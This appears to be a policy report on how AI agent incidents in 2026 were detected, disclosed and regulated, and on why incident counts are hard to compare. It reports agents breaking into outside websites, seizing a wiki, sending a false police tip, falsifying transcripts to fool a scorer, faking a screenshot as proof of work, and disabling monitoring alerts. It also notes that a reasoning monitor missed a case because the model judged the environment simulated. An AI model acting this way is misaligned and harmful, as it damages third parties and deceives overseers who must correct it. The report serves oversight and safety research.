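Several OpenAI incidents became public in stages or through outsiders. The Record reported that, after its first disclosure about Hugging Face, the company acknowledged that its agent had breached several more outside services. On 4 September an outside report revealed that a swarm of agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, and turned it into a message board. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed its models were involved.

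In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor comments on what appears to be the same case and says OpenAI did not disclose it because the company initially treated it as a case of a misaligned model, not as a security incident. If that is correct, whether outsiders heard about the event depended on how OpenAI classified it internally, even though the agents had occupied somebody else's website.

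OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unplanned ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* also reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website by agents presumably connected with OpenAI.

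### Why one disclosure leads to others

In a retrospective search, staff go back through old transcripts with a question that nobody had in mind when the tests ran. In July Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the 141,006 transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched again and worked in stages:

1. Staff gathered about 481 million transcripts from security tests, many other tests, training environments and the logs of subordinate agents.
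2. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent.
3. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that the July search had not missed dozens of break-ins, but weaker evidence that there were exactly four. Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the later search, so finding them again is little evidence that the search would find an unfamiliar case. Claude may also have adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, as the judge did in the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic found that a new kind of monitor it was trying out, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that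 the environment was simulated. The live monitors Anthropic now uses to block actions caught such behaviour reliably, but they were not running during these tests.

The October cases came from the same review, and there were more of them partly because Anthropic had widened its search. In a passage that PJ Media quotes, Anthropic says it first looked for incidents as serious as the summer's and then "broadened the search to lower-severity cases". It also extended the review to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access.

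A disclosure by one developer shows others what to look for and makes it more awkward not to look. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review within two days, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to do the same. Bringing in an outside investigator also helps, since preparing for METR's investigation uncovered the January case.

A search of old transcripts can make reported incidents jump even when the agents' behaviour has not changed. Suppose that a developer's agents break into outside systems in 20 runs every quarter, and routine monitoring catches two of those runs. After a year, a competitor's disclosure leads the developer to search all its old transcripts, and it finds 80 per cent of the 72 cases that monitoring missed. The developer then announces about 58 incidents at once, after reporting two in each of the previous four quarters.

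The wave of reports in the second half of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that agents were getting worse then. They may have been, since the models were more capable and could do more when something went wrong. To find out, a developer would have to date incidents by when they happened, search every month's runs in the same way and publish how many runs had internet access each month. Anthropic's large search did part of this, but four incidents are too few to show a trend.

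### How long disclosure takes

Hoefer points out that the Philadelphia case involves at least three different time intervals. The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to the police, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and notified them nine days after that, on 7 October. The public learned of it on 9 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and faster reporting would not have shortened that part.

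Anthropic was also slow to detect but quick to report the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. The oldest went unnoticed for roughly three months, and the company sent out notices three days after finding them. OpenAI was slow both to detect the Medicare breach and to report it. Better monitoring would have helped in all of these cases, but only OpenAI also needed to give notice sooner.

For the organisation under attack, the whole time from the break-in to the notice matters. TechRadar observes that companies typically keep their logs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time they hear from the developer. Australia's 84 days would have left it less than a week to save its logs. The organisations affected in January could have kept such logs only if they had noticed the break-in themselves.

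### Manifold's ledger

Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has compiled a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the ledger's figures as of 30 October 2026, when it contained 59 incidents from between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Only 12 per cent of the incidents came with the exact model and version, and 24 per cent with a full account of the root cause. Companies did not fully disclose 92 per cent of the "core details" about how the agents were set up, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model).

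Manifold benefits commercially if companies worry about badly documented agents, so its rules for classifying incidents matter, but IT Brew reports the percentages without the rules. The share of incidents with a "full" root cause depends on how much explanation Manifold requires. For example, Anthropic's July post explains that a misunderstanding left the internet connection open. One reviewer could accept that as the root cause, while another could ask why the models attacked systems that looked real, a question on which Anthropic later changed its mind. It is easier to judge whether a disclosure names the model and version, although it is unclear how Manifold treats an unreleased model with no public name.

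The ledger also covers a wider group than the developers of leading models. Its incidents range from sandbox escapes to supply-chain compromises, and the definition includes any operator of an agent, so the 70 days is not an estimate of the typical delay at OpenAI or Anthropic.

An incident that began on 15 September could enter the ledger by 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 45 days. Recent incidents with long delays are therefore missing, which makes the median delay too low. Retrospective searches have the opposite effect for a while, because they find old incidents in batches. Incidents that nobody ever discloses have no delay to record, so the median shows at most that half of the known incidents took more than about ten weeks to come out.

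The figures on missing details are more useful, even if the exact percentages are open to dispute, because each omission rules out a particular conclusion:

| Missing detail | What a reader cannot then work out |
|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Whether a product on sale is affected, and whether two incidents involve the same model |
| System prompt and task instructions | Whether the action was forbidden, allowed or simply not mentioned |
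| Reasoning settings | Whether an outside test that fails to reproduce the behaviour used the same conditions |
| Root cause | Whether the fault lay in the model or the test, and whether other tests share it |
| Number of runs with the opportunity | How often the behaviour occurs |
| Date of the action | How long it went unnoticed, and whether such cases are becoming more common |

For customers, the most serious omission is probably the model version. Anthropic's assessment involves an early version of Opus 4.6 that differs from the one it sold, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported incidents involving internal research models. If a disclosure mentioned only "a Claude model", a customer could not tell whether the incident was relevant to the product it uses.

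Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that companies could use CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, as a rough guide. CVE gives each flaw its own definition and entry. Nelson admits the match is imperfect. A software flaw stays in a given version until somebody fixes it, whereas an agent may misbehave in one run and not in the next, so an entry for an agent would also need the number of runs.

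### Reasons for withholding detail

Anthropic's main stated reason for withholding details is to protect those affected. In October it left the outside organisations unnamed at the request of some of them, The Business Times reports, and in July it said that it could not yet release most of its transcripts for the same reason. A transcript of a real break-in may contain customer data, and a company has good reason to keep its name out of reports of an attack it did nothing to invite. Protecting victims justifies withholding names and transcripts, but not dates, model versions or numbers of runs. The justification also no longer applies once the victim goes public, as the Philadelphia police and the State Department did.

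Developers have a good security reason to keep a method secret while the vulnerability it exploits is unfixed. That reason is much weaker once the owners have fixed it, though a full transcript could still help others carry out similar attacks. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident after promising only light redactions, so it evidently thought this risk was manageable in at least one case.

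Developers could have commercial reasons to keep training methods, internal tools and the abilities of unreleased models secret. OpenAI withheld the exact number of runs in the Hugging Face test. Competitors might learn something about the scale of its testing from that number, but they would learn much less from a percentage, which is the figure readers most need.

Hoefer points to legal risk as a motive for withholding information, and one that companies have less reason to advertise. A candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that investigates more thoroughly may also have to hand over more evidence.

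Speed also conflicts with accuracy. OpenAI waited for its investigation into the Medicare breach and did not inform the Australian government for a month. Anthropic published within a week of finding its first three incidents, then had to correct the number of cases, the extent of the damage and the explanation. Anthropic's mistake is the better one to make because readers can revise their opinions after a correction, whereas a victim who is told late may find that the relevant logs have already been deleted. A private notice needs little more than the time of the intrusion and the systems involved, so a developer can send one long before it understands why the model acted as it did.

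None of these reasons justifies keeping the details from an outside investigator who is bound to confidentiality. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with them. But developers still decide whether to grant such access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the *Financial Times* revealed the day before Anthropic announced the agreement that the company had withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI.

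## What do the law and official guidance require to be reported?

Developers published most of these accounts by choice. No break-in by an AI agent has clearly triggered a duty to report under US state law, Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026, and officials and lawmakers disagree about whether the European Union's duty covers tests at all. The main regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Can a laboratory test qualify? |
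|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes, but the threshold is high |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | The state | As in California |
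| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Disputed |
| US federal government | Nobody, under any clear legal duty | Control incidents and near-misses, voluntarily | None | Centres at NIST and the NSA | Yes |

### Why California and the EU differed over Hugging Face

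SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not they have released the model. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
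- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

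OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents in July, but nobody was hurt, and the known damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. Deception is the only ground for mandatory reporting that comes close to applying. Agents falsified their transcripts to fool the scorer they expected, and ExploitGym was not designed to make them do so. A lawyer could still argue that a scorer is not "monitoring", or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The officials' reading is defensible, though an unsupervised attack by about 700 agents is at least some evidence of increased risk.

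The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident isn't much wider. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta note that this definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack.

The difference comes mainly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*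 (Soares, 2026). The European Commission's guidelines on the Act also treat cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but they are not binding.

OpenAI's decision to notify the EU therefore does not prove that the law required it to. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials as saying that both companies informed them before going public. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, so it must have contacted the Commission within about a day. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for staying silent, because its enforcement powers over these developers began only on 2 August.

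OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report about the agents that had taken over DSEwiki. Outside investigators attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the report existed but would not say when it had arrived, so even the date of a report to a regulator can be withheld from the public.

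### Does the AI Act apply during a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The exemption applies most clearly to OpenAI's internal research model, which was never on sale.

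According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, maintain that the current rules do not cover testing.

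Under the Commission's reading, the duty depends partly on whom the agent attacks. If two agents escape in the same way, but one breaks into a service with many European users and the other into a small American firm, only the first incident may fall under the Act. That makes sense for a law that protects the EU market, but it means the number of EU reports would be a poor measure of how often agents escape.

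In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after finding their voluntary accounts insufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request is a preliminary step before formal proceedings, though Fischer and Presta call it an investigation. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has found no breach so far.

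### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially California's definition of a reportable incident. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore probably fall below their thresholds too and not have to be reported.

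President Trump set up a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, wants a process for companies to report incidents promptly, and the force is considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The recommendations are due in the first half of February 2027, depending on whether the 120 days run from the announcement or from mid-October, when the force adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

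The White House announcement of 9 October is better understood as a political demand than as a federal legal duty. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes it as a binding requirement for all AI companies, with no stated penalties. But Clayton was still discussing mandatory reporting as a possibility on 17 October, and six weeks later Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required it. Companies might well comply with the announcement, but there is no statutory trigger or deadline that outsiders could use to check whether they have.

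### What the October guidance adds

The guidance that NIST, CISA and the NSA issued on 16 October is voluntary, and the agencies state that it is not legal advice. It is nevertheless aimed squarely at training and testing, which the state laws and the AI Act mostly treat as a side issue. Three of its ten practices concern reporting, according to the summary in the National Law Review:

- **Affected parties.** Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target. They should share timelines and transcripts with the people who handle the incident there.
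- **Government.** After any report that the law requires, developers should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to the specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should concentrate on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not just on which systems the agent compromised.
- **The public.** Developers should publish information when and where the law requires it, and the summary adds that an independent forensic audit is advisable.

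The advice on government reports would matter most to anyone studying models. An ordinary security report describes how an intruder got in and what it stole. Such a report on the Hugging Face attack could have omitted the agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, because that agent compromised nothing.

The agencies also want organisations to prepare a way of scoring severity before an incident happens, so that staff can quickly decide whom to alert and what to shut down. The scores help outsiders only if developers publish their scales, because severity can mean harm to the victim or misconduct by the agent. METR's grades for overreach and deception measure misconduct. An agent that wipes a real database while believing it is simulated could score high for harm and low for overreach. A failed attempt to deceive supervisors could score high for deception even if it caused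 little harm.

Other parts of the guidance cover the records and checks that make a reliable report possible. Developers should keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, including the actions that a safeguard rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The Hugging Face investigation lacked complete time stamps and an independent judge model.

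Frances Green and Ann Parks expect the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for reasonable care. If courts accept that benchmark, a developer that ignored the practices might have to explain why after an incident, but it would still have no duty to file a report.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The state alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

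California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to state officials that it had "lost control" of its agents more than 80 times in tests, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is the largest number of incidents anyone has attributed to a single developer's agents, and more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Accounts describe these cases differently. The complaint refers to losses of control, while the attorney general's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. International Business Times UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that used a forbidden internet connection to read a manual might count as a loss of control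 without attacking anyone. The cases also vary greatly in size, since one of the 80 is an attack by about 700 agents.

The state says it knows little more than the total. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

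Both could be right. Other developers have reported similar incidents, and nobody has published how many runs produced the 80, so the figure cannot show that OpenAI's agents are worse than anyone else's. But it suggests that an official inquiry can obtain a count that was not in voluntary posts.

The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. The state also seeks court-ordered changes and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which are a much greater threat to the company.

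According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general also notes in the suit that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Under SB 53, this would be a reportable incident if the agents did so by deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

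### Proposals for better reports

GovAI argues that future incidents could reveal important failures without triggering any duty to report them. It recommends that reporting laws cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Developers would then have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had made them and share the lessons across the industry.

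METR's proposal covers what happens after the first report. Following the Hugging Face attack, it urged developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, investigators would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models involved in similar situations. They would also search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

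Such experiments could test explanations that transcripts cannot. For example, a developer might blame a break-in on training that rewarded persistence. The agent's reasoning might fit this explanation, but it would also fit several others. If a version of the model without that training broke in far less often on the same task, that would be stronger evidence for the explanation. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

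*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

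The Irregular test in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website shows how these can combine. The open internet connection and the matching address were contextual factors, and the model made an error of understanding when it mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Training may also have made the model too ready to assume a simulation, which would be a system factor, but neither the network logs nor the transcript alone is enough to tell.

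Ezell and colleagues recommend that a report give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, a description of the agent's tools, and redacted logs. They also recommend that developers keep the complete logs and a history of changes to the model for investigators who ask, with a default storage period that a developer can extend if something goes wrong. For security tests, the default period would have to be long, because Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August.

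### OpenAI's outside assessors

In November, in the same week as the California suit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
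- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

Depending on the task, assessors may see intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. This is much of the access METR had asked for. Apollo will also see records of the behaviour OpenAI's systems flagged and how the company intervened, which could reveal incidents that never became public.

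However, the four organisations assess models and safeguards, and none is tasked with investigating a particular incident. OpenAI also agreed the terms with each of them, so the arrangement cannot replace a law that requires an investigation after a serious incident. The assessments may still produce better evidence than a mandatory form, because an assessor who can run a model can measure how often a behaviour occurs.

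### The case against compulsory disclosure

A duty to report can discourage a developer from searching for incidents. SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer doesn't have to report incidents it never finds. Anthropic searched its old transcripts without a legal order, but a company that expected fines or a lawsuit for each case it found might have searched far fewer. The California suit makes this worry more credible, because the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

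GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. To work, the protection would have to cover what a developer reveals in its report, while leaving it liable for the harm its agents caused and for anything it concealed. Otherwise, a developer could avoid responsibility for harm by reporting it. Lawmakers could also require a minimum amount of monitoring and record-keeping, so that failing to monitor would itself be a breach.

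Reports from outsiders would make it riskier for developers to ignore incidents. In *AI Incidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) favour combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Such reports would help with an occupied wiki, but not when the victim notices nothing, as in the first cases that Anthropic disclosed.

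Wider duties could also overwhelm the regulators. The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff, and it could receive thousands of near-miss reports if every blocked connection counted. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on near-misses, but those fields have had decades to agree on what counts as one. A workable compromise would be to require a regular count of minor cases, along with the number of runs, and a full report only for serious cases.

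Regulators can address developers' concerns about trade secrets and victims' privacy by receiving material confidentially, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. A more serious objection, and a harder one to address, is that reporting requirements give developers a reason not to look for incidents. Safe harbours could weaken that incentive, but for AI incidents they are still only a proposal.

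### What a comparable report needs

A report that meets a legal duty may still be useless for comparing two models. The table combines the requirements and proposals above with the details needed for counting.

| Field | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Definition and unit | The rule for what counts, and whether the total refers to actions, runs or incidents |
| Model | The exact version, whether it was on sale, and its reasoning settings |
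| Stage and task | Training, testing or internal use; the instructions and the permitted scope |
| Tools and safeguards | The agent's tools, permissions and internet access, and which filters and monitors were active |
| Opportunity | The number of runs in which the behaviour could have occurred |
| Search | Which transcripts staff searched, how they searched, and the judge's measured error rates |
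| Conduct | What the agent did, including blocked attempts, near-misses and attempts to deceive |
| Harm and severity | The systems and people affected, and a grade on a published scale |
| Dates | The first action, its discovery, the notice to those affected and the publication |
| Cause | The evidence for each suspected cause, and which causes nobody has tested |
| Investigation | Who investigated, what they could see, and what the developer withheld and why |

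Ezell and colleagues designed their list to explain single incidents, so it has no entry for the number of runs. METR comes closer by asking how often similar incidents occurred during training. Only the rows on opportunity and search let readers calculate a rate from a list of incidents.

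## Can incidents from different developers be counted together?

Incidents from different developers can be listed together, but the number listed for each developer is a poor guide to how its models behave. METR's catalogue of agent incidents is a good test case because it includes incidents from several companies and METR grades them all on the same two scales.

### How METR grades an incident

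The catalogue covers more than hacking tests. METR gives each incident one grade for overreach and one for deception. Its examples of deception in the *Progress Report* include lying to users, discouraging people from looking into a falsehood, and choosing a method because it is less likely to be caught.

An agent can be deceptive without overreaching much, or overreach without much deception. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of METR's findings, mentions an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished the task, which is deception with little overreach. An agent that broke out of its sandbox and openly reported doing so would be overreaching with little deception. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved some of both.

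Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight needed to stop the act. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to detect reliably. If two agents ignore the same prohibition, the one that gets past a stronger safeguard receives the higher overreach score. This is sensible for judging danger, but it means the score reflects both an agent's capability and its propensity to overreach.

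The grader, Opus 4.7, also belongs to the same model family as the models in at least 21 of the 44 incidents. Seven incidents come from its own system card and 14 from the cards for two other Claude models. In the Hugging Face investigation, the judge tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. A grader from the same family might accept an agent's excuses even more readily, which would make Anthropic's incidents look milder than they should.

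Bias in the grader would have a limited effect, because the grader only decides where an incident belongs within its tier. METR has also published the prompts and the individual scores, so another group could repeat the grading with a different developer's model. A change in the gap between Claude incidents and the others would suggest that one of the graders is biased, whereas an equal shift in all the scores would only mean that one is stricter.

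### Where the 44 incidents came from

| Source | Incidents | How METR obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 | It chose the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident that had enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies in METR's risk assessment | 2 | They shared them privately, on condition of anonymity |

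Anthropic's cards supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, OpenAI's supplied three, and Google's and Meta's supplied none. Anthropic's higher count is much more likely to reflect how many individual cases it describes than how badly its models behave. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview alone supplied 13 incidents. If that card had said only that such behaviour occurred occasionally, it would have added no incidents to the catalogue, however often the behaviour occurred.

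The 44 incidents also come from different settings. METR believes that most of the public ones happened in real use, whereas its own 18 come from tests. We therefore can't calculate an overall incident rate, because the incidents don't come from a single set of runs.

METR's tests measure frequency better than its catalogue does. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. That figure has a denominator, although it leaves out failed attempts to cheat.

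METR does not present the catalogue as a ranking. It collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave it access to internal models and information. The companies could withdraw without an announcement at any time before approving the release of any private information, and they could redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR says it "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies" and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

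These concessions probably helped secure the companies' cooperation, since few would share internal models if they would be publicly ranked. But they also mean that the lack of comparisons in the report isn't evidence that the companies are equally safe.

### From misbehaviour to a published case

The same difficulty affects any list of disclosed incidents. The number of cases a developer publishes depends on four things:

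published cases = runs × rate × share detected × share disclosed

The rate is the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs. The share detected is the proportion of those cases that the developer notices, and the share disclosed is the proportion of noticed cases that it makes public. Here is an invented example with two developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
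| Rate | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Cases that occur | 20 | 60 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Cases detected | 16 | 12 |
| Share disclosed | 75% | 25% |
| **Cases published** | **12** | **3** |

B's agents misbehave three times as often as A's, but B publishes a quarter as many cases because it makes only 5 per cent of its cases public, while A makes 60 per cent public. If B adopted A's monitoring and disclosure, it would publish 36 cases, and its agents would appear to misbehave twelve times as often as before even though their behaviour had not changed.

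A published count on its own sets only a minimum. Twelve cases in 10,000 runs mean that at least 0.12 per cent of A's runs contained the behaviour, and three cases mean at least 0.03 per cent for B. To rank the two, a reader would need to know that differences in runs, detection and disclosure could not explain the gap in counts. METR's catalogue includes 21 public incidents from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. If the two companies had equal runs and equal rates, this gap would arise if Anthropic published seven times as large a share of its cases. Differences in how the companies write up incidents could easily produce that.

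Little is known about actual detection rates. Anthropic's search in July found three of the four break-ins that the company now knows about, so its detection rate was at most 75 per cent, and lower if other break-ins remain undiscovered.

OpenAI chose not to disclose the case of the agents that took over the German wiki because it considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This rule is reasonable for a research publication, where another example of a known behaviour adds little, but it skews incident counts, because the more often something happens, the smaller the share that becomes public. METR's choice of the most interesting cheating solutions has the same effect.

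OpenAI has since changed its practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that in September the company published a reporting framework and six incidents from the previous six months, and promised to release future cases sooner, even before fully fixing the behaviour. If OpenAI keeps that promise, its incident count will rise for reasons unrelated to its models.

The formula also treats all cases as equally likely to become public, although some are much more likely to than others. A break-in that the victim notices may become public even if the developer doesn't want it to, whereas an agent lying to a scorer has no victim who could complain. Published cases are therefore probably more serious than average.

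Some incidents can't be confidently attributed to any developer. The research laboratory Transluce found unsuccessful attempts by agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The attempts resembled activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link them to the company, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

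### Why the totals for 2026 differ

Four totals for agent incidents appeared in 2026, and each measures something different:

| Total | Who counted | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | TechRadar | Accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published from July to October 2026 of unauthorised actions in training or testing |
| 44 | METR | Acts that were clearly against the user's intention, in tests and in real use, which METR had collected by May 2026 |
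| 59 | Manifold | Publicly reported harmful acts from July 2025 to September 2026 that the operator did not intend, whoever the operator was |
| More than 80 | California, citing OpenAI's admissions | Losses of control over agents in tests at OpenAI alone |

TechRadar's count of 30 and METR's count of 44 almost certainly don't overlap, because METR had published its 44 incidents by May and TechRadar's period begins in July. The Decoder still gave METR's total as 44 after the Hugging Face attack, the best-known incident of the year, became public, so that total does not include it. Adding the two totals would not give a figure for the year, because METR counts only acts in which the agent knowingly went against its user, while TechRadar includes models that mistook a real company for part of the exercise.

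Even similar totals can cover different cases. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in the TechRadar article that, by his own tally of laboratory reports and documented instances, the true number is "most likely over 80". He doesn't list the cases, so nobody can check how many of them are among California's 80.

The security vendor PointGuard AI (2026) had already announced "nearly 80" incidents in February, but it counts many kinds of AI-related security incident, including data leaks and flaws in AI software, in which an agent may have done nothing wrong. It also dated more than half of them to the first 90 days of 2026, although it published the announcement on 18 February, the 49th day of the year.

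What counts as one incident makes an even bigger difference. One of OpenAI's six September incidents covers 27 task summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports, lists the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part, as one incident. It also lists AISI's July test as one incident, although the test involved both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A tally by company would count that test twice, and a tally of published accounts could count it three times, because AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each described it, though Anthropic did not do so until 23 October.

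A total based on a broad definition can be almost useless for studying agents. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents in May, June and July 2026, but they include price-setting algorithms and the scoring of job applicants. The database lists them by the date of the incident, and the first is from March. Because incidents can be added months after they happen, a chart by incident date will always undercount the latest months.

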